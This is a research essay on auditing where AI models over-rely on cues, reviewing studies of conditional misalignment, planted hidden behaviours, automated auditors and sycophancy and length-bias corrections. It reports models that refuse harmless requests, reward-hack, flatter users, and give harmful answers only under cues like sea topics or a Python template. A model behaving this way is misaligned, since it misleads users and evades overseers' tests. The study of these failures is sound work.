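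Regions that merely stand in for the property that matters are the most fragile. PLATO, a trial of two drugs that prevent blood clots, found one of them superior on every continent except North America, where it seemed inferior. Geography doesn't itself change how a drug works, so analysts looked for a difference between the patients or their treatment that could explain the result. *A Workflow for Evaluating Regional Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (2026) describes how they adjusted for a candidate characteristic and checked whether the difference between regions shrank. In the paper's simulations, the workflow attributed the variation to the underlying characteristic rather than the geographical label, as long as the data included that characteristic.

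The help service could use the same check. The gap may seem to affect requests from the mobile app because people type short questions on their phones. If so, adjusting for question length should shrink the difference between the app and the website. A map that listed the app rather than question length would fail once app users began dictating long questions.

### What to report

Chemical regulators already require a statement of where a model works. Companies use (quantitative) structure–activity relationship models, or (Q)SARs, to predict properties such as toxicity from a chemical's structure. In its *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), the OECD asks for "a defined domain of applicability". This domain is the range of chemical structures, properties and mechanisms for which the model can make reliable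 predictions.

Experience showed that documenting the model was not enough. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) explains that even a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions, and it adds checks on each prediction, including whether the substance lies within the model's domain. Model developers complete one reporting form, users of a prediction complete another, and regulators assess both with checklists. Checklist items can be marked "not documented", which distinguishes missing evidence from failure. The model must also be reassessed for each regulatory purpose.

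Model cards are a looser precedent for AI developers. These short documents describe what a model is for and how well it performs, sometimes with separate results for different groups. A map could be attached to one. The format below is a proposal, not a published standard, and combines elements of these practices with the medical guidance. The entries describe one region of the help service's map, tested on 200 fresh pairs.

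| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cue and edit | Longer of two answers; a language model rewrote each answer twice, and a reader found no other differences in 60 pairs |
| Standard of warrant | Preferences of customers, with one vote per pair; the developer and a customer panel agreed on it before testing |
| Region in words | Questions that a single fact can answer |
| Share of traffic | 30%, measured in the month of the test |
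| Reliance | +30 points (+24 to +36) |
| Warrant | 0 points (−7 to +7) |
| Gap | +30 points (+21 to +39); +16 to +44 after correction for 20 regions |
| Verdict | Unjustified use, with a margin of 10 points |
| Origin of the region | Found in earlier data, then registered with its direction and tested on fresh pairs |
| Untested regions | Short factual questions in languages other than English (no pairs); refund requests (12 pairs, too few) |
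| Model version | Reward model 4.1; retest after any update |

The entry on origin matters because readers should treat planned and unplanned findings differently. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, a review of studies that pool patient records from several trials, recommends that reports clearly separate the two.

The units also matter because, as Kent and colleagues point out, whether an effect varies can depend on the scale. Suppose in one region the judges choose the longer answer 50% of the time and the model 80%, and in another the judges choose it 85% of the time and the model 97%. The first gap is larger in percentage points (30 against 12), but the second is larger in log-odds (1.74 against 1.39). Kent and colleagues favour absolute differences for medical decisions, and percentage points are also easier for an overseer to interpret.

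They also call a difference between patients clinically important if it could be large enough to change the choice of treatment. The margin on a map should likewise be a gap large enough to change what the developer does. Ten points is a sensible margin if the developer would retrain the model over a gap of that size, but not if they picked it because it is a round number.

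## Whether maps help overseers find local failures

A map that passes these checks is worth making only if it helps an overseer find failures that ordinary tests miss. There is good evidence that such failures exist, at least in models that researchers trained to have them, but much less is known about what helps overseers find them.

### Failures that need a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes. In one version of the data, 20% of the recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. Earlier work had shown that training on one narrow kind of harmful output can make a model misaligned in general, so that it gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. To test for this, the researchers wrote an ordinary version of eight open-ended questions and a version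 that mentioned fish or the sea, and collected 100 answers to each.

The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 4.3% when the question was about making quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when it was about guests at a seafood dinner. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness.

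The two versions of a question form a counterfactual pair. On the boredom question, the model's reliance on the sea as a cue for giving a harmful answer is 8.7 points. The warrant is zero, because going fishing is no reason to give someone harmful advice.

Dubiński and colleagues found a larger effect with computer code. They trained models on mixtures of helpful conversations and insecure code. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, misaligned answers to the ordinary questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When the researchers told the models to write their answers inside a Python template, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. With only 20% insecure code, the rates with the template were still 22.3% and 31.2%. GPT-4o's average over all eight questions kept rising with the share of insecure code, but on a question that offered the model one wish, it gave fewer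 misaligned answers at some higher shares.

Harmless training data can have a similar effect. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small open models on advice that was sound in one setting, such as keeping research data so others can reproduce a result. They then asked the models about settings where the same advice would be wrong, such as how a mobile app should handle its users' personal data. Misaligned answers about privacy rose from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%, depending on the model. After training on livestock breeding, where selecting animals by sex is normal, misaligned answers about gender equality rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%.

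General tests barely detected the change. On two of the three that Bakman and colleagues used, no trained model gave more than 2% misaligned answers. On the third, the highest rate was 6.2%, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% before training. But the damage could spread to other topics. Training one Llama model on descriptions of dangerous behaviour, such as animals jumping from cliffs, raised its rate of misaligned answers about privacy from 2.4% to 13%.

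Most of these examples are artificial, but Bakman and colleagues also found the effect with an existing dataset. They selected 391 harmless examples in which the model had to choose between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these gave more misaligned answers about which job applicants to avoid than models trained on 391 random examples from the same dataset.

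An earlier study also suggested that small details can switch a system's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied agents in a simple environment with several possible goals. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals. The researchers often could not explain the choice of goal, but they suggested that subtle features of the environment determined it.

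### What random testing misses

Suppose that 1% of an overseer's test prompts concern the sea, and that the model gives a harmful answer to 8.7% of those and to no others. The chance that 1,000 random prompts reveal no failure is

(1 − 0.01 × 0.087)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.42

With 100 prompts drawn from the region, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.913¹⁰⁰, or about one in 9,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the overseer needs about 3,400 prompts drawn at random from the whole test, or 33 from the region. Sampling from the region takes roughly a hundredth as many prompts because the region makes up a hundredth of the test.

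An overseer may also see a failure without locating it. The 1,000 random prompts produce 0.87 failures on average, and an overseer could easily dismiss a single harmful answer as a fluke, whereas the 100 prompts about the sea produce about nine failures.

But 8.7% is the rate for one question and one model, and it is the highest of the three rates that Dubiński and colleagues highlight. They measured 1.4% for the seafood dinner, and at that rate an audit of 100 prompts from the region would miss the failure 24% of the time. Some local failures are even rarer. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign conversations gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the Python template. That was still about ten times its rate without the template, but an audit of 100 prompts with the template would find no misaligned answers 66% of the time.

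### The argument for maps

The case for maps rests on five premises:

1. Some failures occur mostly in one region of the input space.
2. Ordinary tests contain few prompts from that region.
3. The analyst has listed the right cue and the properties that define the region.
4. The map includes enough cases from the region to reveal the gap.
5. The overseer draws the right conclusion from the map.

The experiments above support the claim that failures can be local. An ordinary test may or may not cover the region where a model fails, but a set of eight general questions will leave out almost every specific context.

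Getting enough cases depends mostly on money, but auditors can easily underestimate how many they need. The audit by Repantis and colleagues described earlier was part of a test of JANUS, their procedure for checking error patterns. JANUS compares a model's error rates on questions with and without each listed property, then uses shuffled labels and fresh questions to screen out chance patterns. On samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, it confirmed none of the 48 patterns tested. But in simulations with the same sample sizes, it confirmed a real difference of 10 percentage points less than 4% of the time. The difference had to be about 37 points for the first benchmark and 47 for the second before JANUS confirmed it in 80% of simulations. The audit is therefore weak evidence about whether the model had local failures.

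The weakest premise is that the analyst listed the right cue and properties. Someone who knew about the fish recipes might think to test questions about the sea, but the Python template is less obvious. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without that instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. But some often did when told never to adopt unexpected characters, the opposite of the training instruction.

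A list that works for one model may also fail for another. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. When a prompt had a similar educational framing, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3% of the time. Listing the right words isn't enough either. Bakman and colleagues reworded their privacy questions to remove the words that most encouraged the bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell but remained well above its level before training.

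To work out how good the list has to be, suppose an auditor can run at most 1,000 prompts and lists 20 candidate regions. As before, the failure affects 8.7% of prompts in a region that makes up 1% of random tests. The table gives the chance of missing the failure.

| Chance that the list includes the region | 1,000 random prompts | 50 prompts per listed region | 500 random prompts and 25 per listed region |
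|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 80% | 53% |
| 50% | 42% | 51% | 36% |
| 90% | 42% | 11% | 12% |

Testing only the listed regions beats random testing if the list has at least a 59% chance of including the region with the failure. An auditor who is unsure whether it does can reasonably split the tests between the two methods. Even a poor list is useful when the region is rarer. If the region makes up 0.1% of random tests, 1,000 random prompts miss the failure 92% of the time, so a list with an 8% chance of including the region does about as well.

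### Searching for the region automatically

An auditor does not have to write the list by hand. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, introduced SURF, a program that searches for behaviour in the wrong context, such as refusing a harmless request. It needs a rubric that describes when the behaviour is appropriate, and a list of properties that a prompt can have. Murray and colleagues extracted their properties from the queries in a public training dataset. The search has four steps:

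1. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five properties from the list.
2. The target model answers them, and a third model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric.
3. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each property a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it.
4. It draws properties for the next round in proportion to these weights, and repeats the process until the scores stop rising.

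Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 such searches in parallel, because each tended to settle on a different group of properties. At ten rounds each, that comes to 54,000 prompts.

The researchers applied SURF to leading models from late 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher". In the search for misplaced refusals, four of the seven models tested wrongly refused all 75 final prompts, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly refused only 1%. Most of the failures they retested persisted after rewording, so those failures did not depend on one exact phrase.

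These percentages measure how well the search worked, not how often users encounter the failures. The weights are not a map, because they show which properties accompany a failure but not which one causes it. An auditor could treat the highest-weighted properties as candidate cues and test them with counterfactual pairs. The search can miss a failure that the rubric does not cover or that depends on an unlisted property, but a list drawn from a whole training dataset is much broader than one a person would write.

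Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for regions more directly. They argue that fixed test sets are too small to reveal rare failures, while programs that optimise a single prompt find wordings no real user would type. Their method therefore searches over categories described in words, such as "The query asks about dogs." For a category c, a language model writes k prompts, the target answers them, and a separate model scores how badly each answer breaks a stated principle. The category's score is the average:

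R(c) = (1/k) Σ r(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ the answer and r the score. One of their two algorithms trains the model that proposes categories to find higher-scoring ones. The other algorithm builds a category from what the worst cases have in common, then drops some of its properties and tests again, which helps to isolate the ones that matter.

In tests with 12 principles and seven models, both algorithms found categories of requests where the models behaved worse than in those the baselines found. One category was requests for lists of prison survival tools, to which GPT-4.1-Mini responded by recommending improvised blades and lockpicks. One of the three sample answers that Rahn and colleagues print for this category is harmless, so testing a single prompt from it could have missed the problem.

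In their work on context confusion, Bakman and colleagues found that the privacy questions and the research-data questions had similar internal representations before training, and that training shifted both in similar directions. This suggests that a developer could also narrow the search by ranking possible contexts by their similarity to the new training data and testing the closest ones first. Nobody seems to have tried this as an auditing method, and Bakman and colleagues regard identifying the vulnerable contexts in advance as the main practical difficulty.

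### How well automated auditors do

An automated auditor is a language model that questions another model to find out what is wrong with it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* to test such auditors. They trained each model from Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, using four training methods per behaviour. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, appear only in certain contexts.

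The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned each target, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an audit counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool, which had the target continue many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. The benefit depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. On the hardest group of models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

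Finding the target's bias towards Anthropic researchers depended heavily on knowing the cue. The auditor rarely found it through ordinary chat. Another tool made the target write the user's side of the conversation, and the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the auditor the cue. The auditor then used ordinary questions to compare how the target treated people from different companies, and found the bias in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 audits of another.

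Some of the audits may have failed because the target models did not clearly show their documented behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, and only seven clearly did. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B. This test is demanding, because a model that misbehaved on 30% of the trigger prompts would fail it, even though few developers would call that model safe.

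### What people conclude from a group of errors

Even if the region is on the list, a person still has to understand what is wrong there. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) studied this step in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, using tools that find error slices. They showed 12 groups of photographs to each of 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning, and asked them to describe, for each group, where an image model failed to detect an object such as a giraffe or a train. Some groups came from the tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random selections of the model's errors.

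The researchers then checked the descriptions on other photographs. They called a description correct if the model's accuracy on matching photographs was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy for that object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

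Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The tools can therefore help, but about half of the descriptions based on PlaneSpot would have led a developer to fix the wrong problem.

Coherent groups did not lead to better descriptions. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched a participant's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because a tool designed to collect errors might gather the giraffes behind trees that the model missed and leave out the ones it found. The group would look coherent, but the model may be no worse at detecting giraffes behind trees than other giraffes.

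Participants also disagreed with each other. Three people saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups the tools produced. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions differed.

A map avoids part of this problem because the analyst first describes each region and then measures the model on inputs from the whole region, including those it handles well. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) approaches errors the same way, starting with a description and gathering all the examples that match it. Overseers can still misread a map, for instance by assuming that a gap on short factual questions also applies to other short questions.

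Newer evaluations have mostly measured other things. *HiBug2* (2025) asked participants which of two debugging tools they preferred, on criteria such as coverage, insight and user experience. In *UNBOX*, Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026) had people assess their tool's descriptions of what an image classifier had learned. *GH-ESD* (2025) used a language model as the judge and found that 74% of its 102 error groups were related to a known failure. Konforti and colleagues also compared their groups with known ones, and gave most weight to whether each group contained a single type of failure. These scores are useful for comparing tools, but the 2023 study suggests that a tool people like, or one that produces tidy groups, may not lead them to the right conclusion.

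### Giving auditors a record of past behaviour

No published study appears to have compared a map of justified reliance with ordinary testing. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which automated auditors received a record of the target's past behavior.

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri, a system in which an auditor model invents a scenario, a target model responds and other models score the result from 1 to 10. Some auditors could read transcripts of the target on a related benchmark, sorted by whether it had misbehaved, which Slater and colleagues expected to help them provoke misbehaviour. They tested three behaviours in coding tasks, with 20 audits for nearly every combination of auditor, target and condition.

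The transcripts had no consistent effect on compliance with harmful instructions or on sycophancy. They had a large effect on reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks. When GPT-5.6 audited Grok 4.5, for example, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1. But auditors who saw only the benchmark's summary achieved most of the same increase. The summary describes a way to provoke reward hacking, which may be why it helped. In a different reward-hacking scenario, the transcripts no longer helped.

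A record can also distract an auditor. When the auditor in the AuditBench study could read summaries of 50 earlier conversations in which Petri had probed the target, its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. It found one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17, but found another, withholding information to protect animals, in 37 instead of 60. Auditors who read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them, and frequently pursued ideas from the summaries that led nowhere. A map could similarly draw attention away from the regions it leaves blank.

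These studies don't settle whether maps help overseers find local failures. An auditor reading transcripts has to work out what the bad ones have in common, whereas a map identifies the region and the cue. Slater and colleagues also measured how badly the target behaved, not whether the auditor could describe where it failed. Still, their results are a reason to test a map before relying on it.

### The missing experiment

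A good test would need to compare maps with a simpler alternative, a table of failure rates by region. Most of the calculated saving comes from testing each region separately, which does not require measuring reliance or warrant. The table would be enough when a judge can recognise the failure from the answer alone, as when a model recommends poison. A map is more useful when no single output is plainly wrong, as when a reward model gives a long answer a high score.

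Researchers could start with a large set of models that have planted failures of both types, in regions of different sizes, and an equal number of sound models. Separate teams would make the maps without knowing what the researchers had planted. They would have the same training data and logs as a real developer, and would have to choose the cues and properties themselves. Human and automated overseers would then audit the models with one of four resources, assigned at random:

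| Resource | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tests only | How often overseers find the failure without help |
| Ordinary tests and failure rates by region | Whether dividing the inputs is enough |
| Ordinary tests and a map | Whether reliance and warrant add anything |
| Ordinary tests and a false map, with the gaps shuffled between regions | Whether any official-looking document has the same effect |

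Every group should have the same total budget, including the cost of the human votes behind a map. Otherwise the map would get credit for gains that came from the extra money. Each overseer would either describe where the model fails or declare it sound. The researchers would check each description on new inputs, as in the study by Johnson and colleagues, and count false alarms on the sound models.

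The experiment would need to be fairly large. If overseers found the failure in 35% of audits with ordinary tests and 55% with a map, each group would need about 95 audits of faulty models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would need more if several audits used the same model.

The researchers should report results separately for failures whose cue and region were on the map-makers' list and for those that were not. If overseers did well on the listed failures but no better than usual on the others, developers should put more effort into searching for new cues before measuring known ones more precisely.

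## Correcting reliance by region instead of everywhere

When a map shows that a model overuses a cue in one region, the simplest remedy is to reduce its reliance on that cue everywhere. In the fictional help service, the reward model's reliance on length was 30 points too high on short factual questions, so the developer might add a length penalty that lowers reliance by 30 points on every kind of request.

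| Kind of request | Warrant | Reliance now | After the uniform penalty | After correcting factual questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for explanation | 20 | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Short factual questions | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Troubleshooting requests | 45 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Average absolute gap | | 18 | 30 | 9 |

The uniform penalty fixes the factual questions, but it makes the model prefer short explanations and troubleshooting replies, which the judges do not. The average absolute gap, weighted by traffic, rises from 18 to 30 points. In this example, raising or lowering reliance by the same amount everywhere always increases the average gap. Correcting only the factual questions halves the original gap to 9 points. The remaining gap comes from troubleshooting, where reliance needs to go up.

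Researchers have measured similar costs for two real cues, a user's stated belief and the length of an answer.

### The user's stated belief

A user's bare opinion is a weak reason for a model to abandon a correct answer, but evidence from the user can be a strong one. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, examined whether models treat the two differently. They gave four leading models multiple-choice questions that the models had already answered correctly, and added a sentence in favour of a wrong answer. They kept the wrong answer the same but attributed it to different sources: the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several experts who agreed or a lookup tool.

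Every type of source changed some answers, but credible sources changed far more answers than the user did. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. It made little difference whether the model expected the user or only a private grader to see its reply. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy comes mainly from overdoing a useful habit, updating on information in the prompt, rather than from seeking the user's approval. The user does have some extra influence, since models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

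The researchers then added questions that the models had answered wrongly, each with a sentence supporting the correct answer, so that half of the claims were true. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' claims, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the claims came from credible sources, Opus 5 adopted 27% and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also failed to adopt at least 46% of the true claims from credible sources. Sonnet 5 adopted at least 96% of the false ones. Shapira and colleagues do not specify how much weight each source deserves, so these figures are not gaps. They judge an update by the support available at the time, so following a textbook that turns out to be wrong need not be an error.

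The difference between the two models could mean only that Opus 5 is more certain of its answers, but the same pattern appeared within single models. System prompts that warned only about the user's opinions made models less responsive to credible sources as well as to those opinions, and the two drops correlated at 0.87 across the leading models. In the fairness benchmark, debiasing prompts similarly made models overlook relevant differences between groups.

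To find out why the two behaviours move together, Shapira and colleagues edited two small open models. They looked for weights whose removal should make sycophantic answers less likely without disturbing ordinary ones, and set 1,000 of them, about one weight in ten million, to zero. On new questions, Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to users 38% of the time instead of 57%, and its general abilities barely changed. One of the anti-sycophancy prompts reduced the rate to 22%, but lowered the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 62% to 37%.

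The researchers selected the weights without using any examples of credible sources, but removing those weights still weakened the model's response to credible sources. The table shows, in log-odds, how far a claim moved each model towards the answer the claim supported.

| Model and claim | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, false claim from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
| Llama, true claim from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% |
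| Qwen2.5-7B, false claim from the user | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, true claim from a reliable source | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |

The edit removed a larger share of Llama's useful response than of its harmful one. The result was better in Qwen, but the edit still removed a quarter of its response to reliable corrections.

### Training a model to resist pressure and accept evidence

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy and rational updating separately in four open models, using questions about common misconceptions, obscure facts, claims to verify and word problems. If a model's first answer was correct, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the correct one. In another condition, the user presented the same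 note as their own view.

| Model | Gives in to pressure | Corrects itself given a note | Corrects itself when the user presents the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

In the region where the user disagrees without giving evidence, the disagreement deserves almost no weight, but all four models give it some. In the region with a reference note, the models often fail to update on good evidence.

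Ma and colleagues then trained each model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Training only on examples of resisting pressure made the models give in less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In 9 of those 12, at least one of the two measures of updating got worse. The largest loss was on fact-checking, where Llama-3.1-8B gave in 33 points less often but also corrected itself 49 to 54 points less often. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure best before training and gave in more often afterward on every dataset. This is a good reason not to apply a correction where the map shows little to correct.

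Training on both kinds of example worked better. On fact-checking, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 26 points less often and updated slightly more often. But in 7 of the 16 combinations, joint training failed to improve both behaviours. The study used only notes that supported the correct answer, so a model could have done well by following any note it received.

The remedy that Ma and colleagues explore is a form of steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it answers. They estimated one vector for giving in to pressure, v_y, and another for updating on evidence, v_u. The cosine similarity between the two was typically about 0.6, so pushing one unit against the first also pushes 0.6 units against the second. To separate them, the researchers subtracted the shared part:

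v_y⊥ = v_y − [(v_y · v_u) / (v_u · v_u)] v_u

They did the same for v_u. At a similarity of 0.6, the remaining vector has 80% of the original's length and no component along the other vector.

Ma and colleagues counted a setting as selective if it improved both measures of updating without making the model give in more often. Subtracting the shared part raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. The best one for Llama-3.1-8B made the model give in 9.4 points less often and update 1.5 to 4.5 points more often. They call this a preliminary exploration. They tested it on one dataset and highlighted the best setting for each model, so a developer should expect smaller gains on new questions.

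Evidence is not the only property that changes how much a model defers to its user. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested 18 models on 349 disputed or factual claims, with about 32 prompts for each claim that ranged from sceptical to convinced. Other models estimated the probability that each prompt and each response expressed. For every claim, the researchers fitted

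logit(c) = α + β logit(v)

where v is the probability the user's prompt expresses, c is the probability the response expresses, and logit is the log-odds. The score is 100 times the average β, so a score of 20 means that the response moves about a fifth as far as the user does. Because the researchers removed prompts that contained new evidence, the warranted score is roughly zero and any positive score is a gap.

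In ordinary conversation, the flagship models of August 2026 scored between about 0 and 28. When the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, they scored between 17 and 70, even though Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where the truth clearly mattered. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from about 0 to 19. Testing only conversations would have revealed nothing to correct in that model, and training all the models to defer less in conversation would have addressed the smaller problem.

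### What uniform length correction does

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, corrected reward models for length regardless of the kind of prompt. They first trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then continued training the reward model to match human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. The table shows how often the reward models agreed with people's choices on test pairs.

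| Reward model | All pairs | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The correction lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 points where people had chosen the longer answer and raised it by 9 to 19 where they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy barely changed. Zhao and colleagues argue that the loss is not a real decline, because a model that always picked the longer answer would get every pair in the middle column right without understanding any of them. Language models trained with the corrected reward models also did better in later tests, which supports this view. But the researchers acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers, for instance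 to open-ended questions, and that some users ask for them. The table can't show how much of the loss came from dropping a shortcut and how much from ignoring a good reason to prefer the longer answer, because it groups pairs by which answer people chose instead of by what they asked.

Bu and colleagues proposed that the value of length depends on the question, and they built a correction that adapts to the prompt. This is closer to correcting by region, but it does not guarantee success. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists their paper as one of 5 works, out of 30 surveyed, that show the true quality of answers falling in some setting.

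The same paper gives direct evidence that one correction can leave opposite errors in different regions. The researchers re-tested a published length correction on five reward models. On general instructions, with all prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But when the researchers compared answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this correlation was larger in magnitude than the original one. On school mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction, and the four strongest did so more than before.

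### When a correction moves the problem to another cue

A correction can also increase a model's reliance on a different cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* takes its name from this effect and demonstrates it with a small Llama model, trained by reinforcement learning on a reward with a length penalty:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − λn/100

Here R is the original reward for response y to prompt x, n is the number of tokens in the response, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, while its accuracy on open-ended general-knowledge questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not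 change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

Training without the penalty did not change the model's confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both. The paper's explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models score the resulting confidence highly. Accuracy may have fallen simply because a model penalized for length has less room to work out an answer. Measurements of length could not reveal this damage.

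The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because the outcome depends on which model later trains against the corrected reward, and that model will produce answers the test set does not contain. The remedy is to train a model against the corrected reward, or at least have the reward model select the best of several new answers, and then measure quality and other cues in the output.

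Regional corrections carry the same risk. If the help service lowered its reliance on length for factual questions, it would need to check whether confident wording had started to raise scores on those questions.

### Conditional regularisation

Another way to limit the damage is to specify more carefully what the correction should leave alone. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sorted responses into groups by a cue such as length, and added a penalty during training when the distribution of rewards differed between groups. The unconditional version compares all responses, so it pushes the reward R towards complete independence from the cue Z:

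R ⊥ Z

The conditional version makes the comparison separately among responses that people chose and responses they rejected. With L as the label "chosen" or "rejected", it aims for

R ⊥ Z | L

The difference between the unconditional and conditional penalties matters when a cue is a fair proxy. If customers mostly choose long troubleshooting answers, those answers should score higher on average than short ones. The unconditional penalty discourages this gap, while the conditional penalty allows it because it compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers.

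Neither the unconditional nor the conditional penalty was consistently better across the experiments. In a test of sycophancy, the researchers trained models on data where the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually appeared in the chosen response. All 50 sampled answers contained the phrase for 93% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 63% with the unconditional penalty and 20% with the conditional one. However, the prompts followed a template in which the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing was often accurate. The test therefore cannot distinguish a drop in flattery from a drop in justified agreement.

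When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the conditional penalty reduced the influence of irrelevant topics the most, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned those topics fell from 74% to 58%. With the unconditional penalty, accuracy rose to 88%. On shoe reviews, the conditional penalty gave much higher accuracy than the unconditional one. Wang and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

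"Conditional" does not mean regional here, since both versions treat factual questions and troubleshooting alike. A regional version would apply the penalty only in a set of regions A where the map gives the cue no warrant:

R ⊥ Z | X ∈ A

where X is the input. This is a proposal that none of the experiments tested.

### Adding good examples in the context that causes trouble

The third case is conditional misalignment. Earlier work showed that a model trained on harmful data can look safe on ordinary questions but misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Mai and Kaczér (2026) attribute this in *ContextLift* to a false association between the context and harmful answers. In their experiments, every example with a medical context also has a harmful answer, while the added safety examples have neither. The model can therefore treat the context as the signal to misbehave.

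Their method breaks the association in three steps:

1. Take the opening sentences of random training prompts, up to the first request, and keep those between 6 and 60 words long. These usually describe the user's situation.
2. Copy ordinary safety examples and attach one of these openings to each copy, leaving the good answer unchanged.
3. Mix the originals and the copies into the training data.

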